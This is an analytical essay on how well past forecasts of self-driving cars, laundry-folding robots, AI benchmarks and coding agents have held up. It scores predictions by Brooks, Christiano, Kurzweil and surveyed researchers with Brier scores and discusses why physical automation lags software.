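In January 2025 Brooks added a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", for results that appear to have arrived much sooner than he predicted but still depend on people. Waymo is his main example. He contrasts it with his own company, Robust AI, whose warehouse robots have no remote operators. But he adds that anyone in the warehouse can redirect a robot by taking hold of it, so people help these robots too, but in person.

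The category includes information that a plain "wrong" would omit. Companies in the 2010s promised cars that would drive themselves, and most passengers do not know how often a Waymo receives human advice. But Brooks introduced the category seven years after making the predictions, when one of them had started to look wrong, and he set no limit on how much help a car may receive. Critics on technology forums have pointed out that almost any car would fail such a test. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so if every car needed help once every 1,000 miles, people would have to help more than 3 billion times a year.

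Brooks has also been inconsistent about whether remote help counts. For the 50-city prediction, he originally meant "really driverless" services, but he decided to include those with remote help because the world had changed, and excluded only cars with a safety driver in front. That was generous, since it made the prediction easier to disprove, but he expected to be right either way. Under the same rule, Waymo's San Francisco service disproves his "no earlier than 2032" prediction by about seven years. It seems fairer to count this as a miss, since nobody drives the car and the prediction didn't mention remote advice. Even with one badly pessimistic prediction, his record would still be much better than that of the companies he was arguing with.

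### A 60 percent forecast that failed

Unlike Brooks, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave his forecast a probability. In April 2016 he estimated a 60 percent chance that driverless ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He had been offering bets on it at even odds since early that year. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him, so he made about a dozen bets, all of which he lost.

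He bet mainly to test a general belief, not for profit. The belief was that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology cannot do yet. At even odds, someone who believes he has a 60 percent chance of winning expects to gain 20 cents per dollar staked. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about self-driving cars. His estimate fell to between 50 and 60 percent in mid-2017 and below 50 percent by 2018.

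In July 2023 only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly met the terms of Christiano's bets. One reader of his account proposed counting Cruise, which was operating in or preparing to enter eight cities, though Christiano would have lost even with all eight. Others replied that Cruise had a waiting list and that many of its San Francisco users could ride only in half the city, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

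The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent for something that does not happen scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, so Christiano did worse on this question than someone who knew nothing about it and said 50 percent.

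| Forecast | Score if it does not happen | Score if it happens | Average score if the real chance is 35 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 30 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The 10 percent forecast scored best in July 2023, but it would have scored terribly if the cars had come on time. To judge which forecast was reasonable in 2016, one would need to know the real chance at that date. If that chance was *q* and the forecaster said *p*, the average score over many similar cases would be

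*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the one whose *p* is closest to *q* scores best on average. But we can't determine *q* from a single event, because we observe only whether the cars arrived.

The miss is some evidence against the higher forecasts. The chance of a miss was 40 percent if the 60 percent forecast was right, 70 percent if the 30 percent forecast was right, and 90 percent if the 10 percent forecast was right. A reader who first thought the three forecasts equally likely to be right should now give them weights of 20, 35 and 45 percent. She should trust the optimist less but not dismiss him. The dozen bets don't change this, because they were all about the same event. Ten failures on unrelated questions, each rated at 60 percent, would be much stronger evidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster would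 have that much bad luck only about once in 10,000 times.

Christiano wrote in 2023 that, with the same evidence, he would now say 30 to 40 percent, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. He thought the sceptics were overconfident too because the number of cities depended on things nobody could have known in 2016, such as a pandemic that hurt the whole ride-hailing business. Forecasts of 10 and 60 percent would get the same average Brier score if the real chance was 35 percent, halfway between them, but that relies on his own revised estimate. If the real chance was 20 percent, the sceptics' 10 percent would have averaged 0.17 and his 60 percent would have averaged 0.32, where lower is better.

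### When did the tenth city come?

After Christiano lost the bet, a reader asked whether he would take the same even bet for July 2028. He said he would, and that his median estimate was about 2.5 years until the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. That put the date at the end of January 2026. Waymo announced its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026.

Whether that was also the tenth of the 50 largest cities depends on how Orlando, one of four places Waymo opened that day, is counted. The city has fewer than 350,000 residents and ranks around 60th, but its metropolitan area is among the 25 largest. Who could ride also complicated the scoring. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride*, only people selected from those who had downloaded the app could take the first trips in the four new cities, and the company planned to open the service to everyone later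 in the year.

| What counts | When the tenth arrived |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas | 24 February 2026 |
| Cities themselves, with San Jose separate from San Francisco | 24 February 2026 |
| Cities themselves, one for each Waymo market | April 2026, with Nashville |
| Cities where anyone can ride without an invitation | Later in 2026 at the earliest |

Counting one city per market seems closest to what he meant, so Nashville was probably the tenth, and his forecast was off by about three months. That is very good for a forecast two and a half years ahead, but it was partly luck. He had changed the figure from 2 years to 2.5 within a minute of posting it, and he said the edit showed how unstable his estimate was. For a stricter version, in which the cars could handle more than half of all commutes in each city, his median was 3.5 years, which have not yet passed.

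### Two forecasts about the wrong car

On the last day of 2011, Daniel Reeves (dreeves, 2011) predicted in *2011 Plus or Minus a Decade* that in 2021 he would personally have a car that could drive entirely by itself, at least on freeways. He had taken a demonstration ride in one of Google's cars in Mountain View, and he made the forecast about his own life so that a demonstration would not count. In January 2022 he marked it false, adding "But soooo close!" He said he could almost have called it true if he had moved to Phoenix, where Waymo's taxis had nobody in the driver's seat.

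His verdict is right, but the Phoenix taxis were further from his forecast than he suggests. He could not have owned one, and they did not take the public on freeways, the only place he had said his car would drive itself. A car he could have bought in 2021 could steer itself on a freeway, but he would have had to watch the road.

dreeves gave himself three out of seven overall. He counted a prediction of "scary political nastiness" as false because it was too vague to deserve credit, a stricter rule than most forecasters apply to themselves. He counted another as true, that computers would make no progress towards holding a reasonable conversation. ChatGPT appeared ten months after he graded it, so a forecast for 2023 instead of 2021 would have failed.

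A bet between two well-known programmers will probably raise a similar dispute about which car they meant. In 2022 John Carmack, who helped create the video game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, $10,000 that Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major US cities by 1 January 2030, with the money going to charity. They defined a major city as one of the ten most populous. Waymo already sells driverless rides in several of those, but its cars are Level 4, so Carmack has not won, though it may seem so to a passenger in Los Angeles. Level 4 service in all ten cities by 2030 would not win him the bet either.

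We can also infer little from the stake about how confident either man was. An even bet implies only that Carmack thought the chance was above 50 percent and Atwood thought it was below. Christiano's 60 percent can be included in a calibration record with his other forecasts, but the bet can only be scored as a win or a loss.

### Grading Kurzweil

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that most roads would have automated driving systems in 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) quotes this prediction and marks it as wrong. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded all his predictions for 2019. Their organiser split the text into 105 statements, and the volunteers made more than 3,000 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false.

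| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12 percent |
| Weakly true | 12 percent |
| Cannot decide | 10 percent |
| Weakly false | 15 percent |
| False | 52 percent |

Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* notes that those predictions did considerably worse than his predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers graded 172 of the 2009 statements, from the same book, and found them roughly evenly divided between right and wrong.

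Using many graders reduces the risk, present in Brooks's and Reeves's methods, that one person's sympathies decide the result. But the percentages still depend heavily on the grading rules. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers had to ignore how trivial or specific a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The scores also depend on how the text is divided into predictions. If three of a prediction's four parts come true, a grader who scores the parts separately gives it 75 percent, while one who requires all four to be right gives it zero.

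The organiser also asked the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote. This was false in 2019 and true for a while in 2020, though because of the pandemic rather than any advance in technology.

Someone who had graded Kurzweil's earlier predictions wrote in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. To this grader, the pattern seemed even stronger in his predictions for 2019. For example, Kurzweil expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money to perform 20 million billion calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* estimates that even a more expensive desktop was about a thousand times slower.

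### What researchers expected of laundry and trucks

Famous forecasters may not represent the people who know a field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them responded, 21 percent of those invited. Respondents and non-respondents had similar seniority, citation counts and nationalities, so the sample probably represented machine-learning researchers fairly, though it was not a sample of roboticists.

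The survey asked about folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and about automating the whole job of a truck driver. One group of researchers gave the number of years until an event had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible, and the other group gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. The medians come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

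| Question | Folding laundry | Truck driving |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 2 | 5 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 5.5 | 10 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 10 | 20 |
| Chance within 10 years | 55 percent | 50 percent |
| Chance within 20 years | 95 percent | 75 percent |

Grace and colleagues combined both groups' forecasts and got a 50 percent chance that machines could fold laundry by the start of 2022, 5.6 years after the survey, and drive trucks by 2027. In 2022, no robot came close to matching a shop employee at folding laundry. By mid-2026, ten years after the survey, DYNA's robot could fold about 40 shirts an hour, which is still slow for someone who folds shirts for a living.

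The two groups came from the same population and answered at the same time, but they disagreed about that ten-year mark. The researchers who gave dates were 90 percent sure that robots would fold laundry by 2026, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 55 percent. If that did not happen, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second 0.30, so the experts' score on laundry depends on which group is counted. AI Impacts found that people consistently forecast later dates when asked for a probability. Only 30 researchers answered the laundry question, however, so chance may account for part of the gap there.

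The survey's definition of "feasible" makes a firm verdict harder. A task counted if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it less than a year after choosing to. Nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done, so an optimist can argue that a determined effort in 2025 would have produced a robot as fast as a shop employee. Epoch AI's finding that robots usually work at a third to a tenth of human speed makes this doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

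The researchers' forecast for truck driving looks better, though its 2027 date has not yet passed. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks in 2025. But the question required machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, including driving in snow, reversing into crowded yards and checking the load. That had not happened by mid-2026, so the forecast of a 50 percent chance within ten years scores 0.25, the same as a coin toss.

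*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 16 researchers surveyed in 2019 gave laundry a median chance of 55 percent by 2029. The earlier survey had given the same chance by 2026, also ten years ahead. This suggests that researchers had moved the date back without becoming more pessimistic about the next ten years. They disagreed widely, though, with one giving 10 percent and another 100 percent.

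### Who was too optimistic?

Christiano disagrees with the common view that experts were wildly overoptimistic about self-driving cars. Almost everyone he asked in 2016 thought 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on the cars said that figure seemed crazy. He thinks the evidence for wild optimism consists of company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk.

The survey gives him some support. The researchers who gave dates for the automation of truck driving put the chance at 10 percent within five years and 50 percent within ten. A straight line between those points gives about 26 percent at seven years, less than half of Christiano's 60 percent for taxis over a similar period. The comparison is rough, because automating every part of a trucker's job is harder than running taxis in ten cities. But the survey doesn't suggest that the profession expected driverless vehicles everywhere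 by 2020.

Investors can justify a high valuation without thinking success is likely. SoftBank's 2018 investment valued Cruise at about $11.5 billion. For an investor who thought Cruise would be worth $100 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, a 12 percent chance of success would have justified that price.

His own sample is weaker evidence because he was looking for people to bet against him at even odds, and anyone who agreed with his 60 percent had no reason to take the bet or argue about it. Like Musk, GM, Ford and Lyft gave dates that they missed badly, even though they had engineers working on the problem. Whatever those engineers believed privately, their employers told investors and the public something much more hopeful.

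Brooks (2021) remembers the same years differently. He recalls that people accused him of pessimism for predictions he considered realistic, and he later found that even those had been slightly too hopeful. His account is compatible with Christiano's, because Christiano was describing private conversations with specialists, while Brooks was responding mostly to executives and the press. By May 2019, weeks after Musk promised a million robotaxis, Brooks thought scepticism about driverless cars was becoming "the common wisdom" (*AGI Has Been Delayed*).

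On laundry, though, the specialists themselves were too optimistic. Their forecast of a 50 percent chance by early 2022 was a reasonable miss, but their 90 percent chance by 2026 was incautious even without any exaggeration by journalists. Some of the researchers may have seen laundry as a problem of recognising shapes, which their field was then solving quickly, and given less thought to the robot's gripper.

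Lists of failed predictions don't show how common such mistakes were. The Star's *Flying cars, hyperloops and the other 2020 tech predictions* (2019) looked back on forecasts for 2020 that had not worked out, and noted that executives tend to choose round numbers as deadlines. CNN published a similar retrospective, which mentioned a prediction that robots would be doing our laundry by then. A writer who picks the ten most embarrassing failures from 100 forecasts could produce the same list whether 30 or 90 of the forecasts had failed. Round-number deadlines make this worse because they give journalists many forecasts to choose from in the same December.

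The 2016 survey avoids that problem because its organisers fixed the list of 32 tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. The list also includes tasks that AI managed earlier than forecast. The surveyed researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades within 9.6 years, by early 2026. Chatbots were writing such essays by 2023, about three years early. Robots were still folding shirts more slowly than a shop assistant at that point.

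## What do these misses show about forecasting AI?

The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates that were too late for AI writing essays and too early for AI folding shirts, so AI doesn't always arrive later than people expect. Many people still see self-driving cars as a warning about AI in general. Because the cars looked nearly finished in 2014 and still aren't everywhere, these people think AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, might take just as long. Whether that follows depends on why the cars were late and whether other systems face the same obstacle.

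### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. It drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He led work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* why the cars had taken a decade. Karpathy replied that they still weren't finished.

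Andrej Karpathy calls the path from demonstration to product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and each additional nine, such as going from 90 to 99 percent, takes as much work as the first. By his rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. If a product needs six, a good demonstration represents about a sixth of the work.

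Karpathy thinks this applies wherever errors can do serious harm, including in professional software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel suggested that a coding agent might not need to be as reliable as a human driver, who he said goes about 400,000 miles between mistakes. But he accepted that an agent writes code so fast that even a low error rate would produce frequent errors.

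Nines that take equal work can take different amounts of time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares the speed of progress in several fields. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For driving, it used Tesla owners' records of how far the software drove before they took over. If failures occur at a constant rate, the horizon is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the average time between them. Tesla's horizon doubled roughly every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software, mathematics contests and science questions.

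METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are about five times shorter than those they complete half the time. That fits a curve on which the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task's length doubles. If the curve holds at higher success rates, tasks a model completes 99 percent of the time are about 200 times shorter than those it completes half the time. With a constant failure rate, as METR assumes for driving, they are 69 times shorter.

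| Improvement | Tesla's driving, doubling every 20 months | Software tasks, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A horizon ten times as long | 5.5 years | 13 months |
| From 50 to 99 percent success on tasks of the same length | About 10 years | About 2.5 years |

These figures are rough. Nobody has shown that the software curve holds at 99 percent, and Tesla owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work well. Karpathy's count implies about two years per nine of reliability, which is much faster progress than the table shows. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but lacks the data to include it. Even so, the comparison supports Karpathy's claim that there is a long gap between a demonstration and reliable use, but it gives little reason to expect that gap to last as many years in software as it did in cars.

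The gap can still be large in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the best model's horizon at 16 hours or more by spring 2026, close to the limit of what its tests can measure. On the extended curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99 percent reliability only on five-minute tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives unreliability as one reason AI has not taken over many short real jobs despite long measured horizons. METR adds that most of its tasks involve software and that they resemble work for a new hire who knows little about the organisation.

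### Slow deployment

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader argument for expecting delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society, often with changes to laws and workplaces.

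A better self-driving car can drive in more realistic conditions, where it collects better data that engineers use to improve it again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle in a few hours. The cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much engineers could expand the driving in each round.

Most of their other evidence comes from decisions about people. They found about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what would happen to individuals, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests counted cases that doctors had already spotted. Even where errors matter less, use can spread slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent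 of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

This is good evidence that hospitals and taxi companies will be slow to adopt AI. It is weaker evidence about work in which mistakes do little harm, and almost no evidence about when a new ability will appear, since a firm can take years to trust a system that already works.

Narayanan does think slow adoption can hold back AI's abilities too. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work in organisations. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, asks whether better transfer from fields with plentiful data could remove that limit. Waymo's record offers some support for this possibility. The company took more than five years to get from its first metropolitan area to its sixth, then opened four more on one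 day. But going from driving in Phoenix to driving in Orlando is a much smaller step than going from writing software to booking travel.

A bolder argument, which circulated on online forums in late 2025 and early 2026, holds that AI that can do most mental work cannot be close because driving is still unsolved. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 82,000 vehicles, but it was running only about 2,000 in August 2025, and a company with a finished product would presumably have built more. Tesla had collected data from a vast number of cars and still needed people to supervise them.

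The fleet has since grown to at least 3,000 cars, and a small fleet may reflect cost as much as ability. Still, no car can yet drive everywhere a person can, so that part of the argument is correct. But the conclusion follows only if driving is easier than most mental work. If driving is harder, AI could do a great deal of office work before anyone builds a Level 5 car.

### Is driving an unusual job?

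Paul Christiano drew several lessons after losing his bets on driverless taxis, including that driving may be a poor guide to other work. Most driving is easy, and a driver's main task is to avoid a serious mistake in the rare moments when it isn't. Drivers make thousands of quick decisions in a row with no chance to check them, while programmers can test, rethink and fix their code before anyone uses it.

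Karpathy's point about security holes limits this argument, because tests don't catch everything and some errors cause damage before anyone notices. But the argument seems right for most code, which a company can try out privately, whereas a car eventually has to drive among real pedestrians.

Christiano accepted one general lesson from the cars, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than outsiders would guess from test scores. He gave sceptics only somewhat more weight, because he had thought the outcome that failed to happen was only slightly more likely than not. In 2023 he put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at about 30 percent, close to his revised figure for the taxis. He defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

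He saw one big difference between the two cases. The people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had thought 30 percent was too high for the taxis, while the researchers he most respected in advanced AI thought 30 percent was too low for 2033. This is a reason to take the AI forecast more seriously, but a limited one, because he chose whom to respect and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work on it.

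Robotaxis were late mainly because going from fairly reliable to extremely reliable took so long, but that doesn't explain the delay in household robots. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again, so it should need less reliability than a car, yet household robots are further behind. They are late because they haven't reached even 90% reliability. Physical Intelligence's robots finished about half of their attempts at the Robot Olympics chores.

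Office software avoids several difficulties that self-driving cars and household robots share. Patel pointed out to Karpathy that a car can run only a small neural network, and that every additional robotaxi requires another car, whereas another copy of a program costs little. Karpathy largely agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world."

### Moravec's paradox

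Hans Moravec described a version of this difference in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Moravec's paradox is that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for up to a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and may only seem difficult because people aren't yet very good at it.

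*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) turns the paradox into a way to forecast which tasks AI will automate first. Human genes hold far too little information to store a brain's connections, so Erdil thinks evolution refined the brain's design and the way it learns. It refined them most for skills that are old and important to survival. Nearly everyone became good at those skills, which makes them look easy. A large gap between average and excellent people at a task is therefore a sign that machines will take it over sooner. In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the reasoning parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

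Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything. He argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, which makes the paradox look truer than it is. Recognising objects in images was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. He warns that a breakthrough in robotics could be just as sudden.

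His objection about selection is sound, but forecasters can answer it by choosing the tasks beforehand, as the 2016 survey did. Erdil's forecast also has a known date, and it has matched events so far, though two years is a short test.

Moravec's paradox implies that machines will master chess before household chores, but his forecasts show that it is little help in predicting how much later the chores will come. In 1988 he described seeing and moving as the hard part, yet in 1999 he expected robots to do almost any simple chore by 2010.

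### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
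|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Christiano's 60 percent forecast for the taxis scored 0.36. By this measure, some very careful forecasters were more wrong about mathematics than he was about cars, and they underestimated progress while he overestimated it.

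The same forecasters were too optimistic about some physical technologies. They expected machines to capture between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. This resembles the contrast between writing essays and folding shirts, although the hydrogen forecast was about cost rather than what a machine could do.

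Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule helps only if the trend measures what is being forecast, and GM's progress in tests did not.

Karpathy's forecast for coding agents is a more recent case. In October 2025 he told Patel that the agents impressed him and that he used them every day, but that they still reminded him of schoolchildren. He expected that an agent would not be able to work like an employee for about a decade. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a later interview in which Karpathy said that as of December agents had "really started to actually work" and that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one.

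He had seen a large change within about two months, so he may have been too cautious about when coding agents would become useful. His ten-year forecast may still be right about when a company could leave one in charge, because an employee also has to remember past work, learn the job and be trusted to work alone.

### Three dates for one technology

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three events as one: when a system first works, when it becomes reliable enough to use without supervision, and when it becomes widespread.

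| Question | What would answer it | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| When did it first work? | A complete trip with no human driver | October 2015, Steve Mahan's ride in Austin |
| When was it reliable enough to use alone? | Public rides with no employee on board, and a good safety record | October 2020 in part of the Phoenix area |
| When was it widespread? | A substantial share of all trips | Not yet, despite service in ten metropolitan areas by February 2026 |

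The second date assumes that remote advice is acceptable. Anyone who agrees with Brooks that it isn't would say the event hasn't happened yet. The safety record also came later than the rides.

The third event is further away than you would guess from the number of cities. Waymo's half a million miles a day are about one in every 18,000 miles that Americans drive. If Waymo doubled its driving every year and total driving stayed the same, it would need nearly 11 years to reach a tenth of the total.

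A forecaster can separate the stages and still allow too little time between them, as Musk did in 2019. He gave Tesla about six months between the first two, which were five years apart for Waymo, and at most another six months to reach a huge fleet.

Each event also needs its own kind of evidence. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan pairs new abilities with test scores, products with studies of people working with and without a tool, early adoption with surveys, and wider change with economic statistics. None of these directly measures whether a system can work without supervision. To judge that, a forecaster needs records of how often people step in and what happens when they don't.

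### Will a robot run a house by 2030?

A forecast by Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, can be divided in the same way. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), Patel asked him when a robot would be able to run a house by itself. Levine first said within "single-digit years", and when Patel pressed him for a median, he settled on five years, which points to September 2030. He also hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing something useful that people wanted done, and would improve from that experience.

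Patel asked why robots wouldn't repeat the history of self-driving cars, with a good demonstration in five years and a product ten years later. Levine replied that machines perceive the world far better than they did in 2009, when Google began its self-driving car project, and that language models give robots some common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. He added that a robot can often correct a mistake and learn from it, and compared this to a parent who would let a child try washing the dishes alone, but not driving.

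Levine's hope for early use has arguably come true, since a company already packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models, though people still step in remotely. Running a house is much harder. Levine describes giving a robot one set of standing instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and leaving it to work for six months or a year. To show that this works at all, a company would need to put a robot in an unfamiliar home for weeks without a remote operator and publish a list of everything it failed to do.

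Showing that a household robot is reliable would require testing it in many homes. A robot that did 30 jobs a day and got 99 percent of them right would still make about two mistakes a week, which might be tolerable if it only dropped socks. The test must be stricter for fires, floods and injuries. To show with 95 percent confidence that they happen less than once in 100 years of use, a company would need about 300 homes to go a year without one. That trial would be large, but far more manageable than the 275 million miles of driving a carmaker needs to run a similar test for deaths.

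Household surveys and the number of owners who keep their robots after the first year would show whether use is widespread. One humanoid company's chief executive expects robots in 10 percent of US households by 2030, or about 13 million households. Levine's forecast could come true that year with only a few hundred robots.
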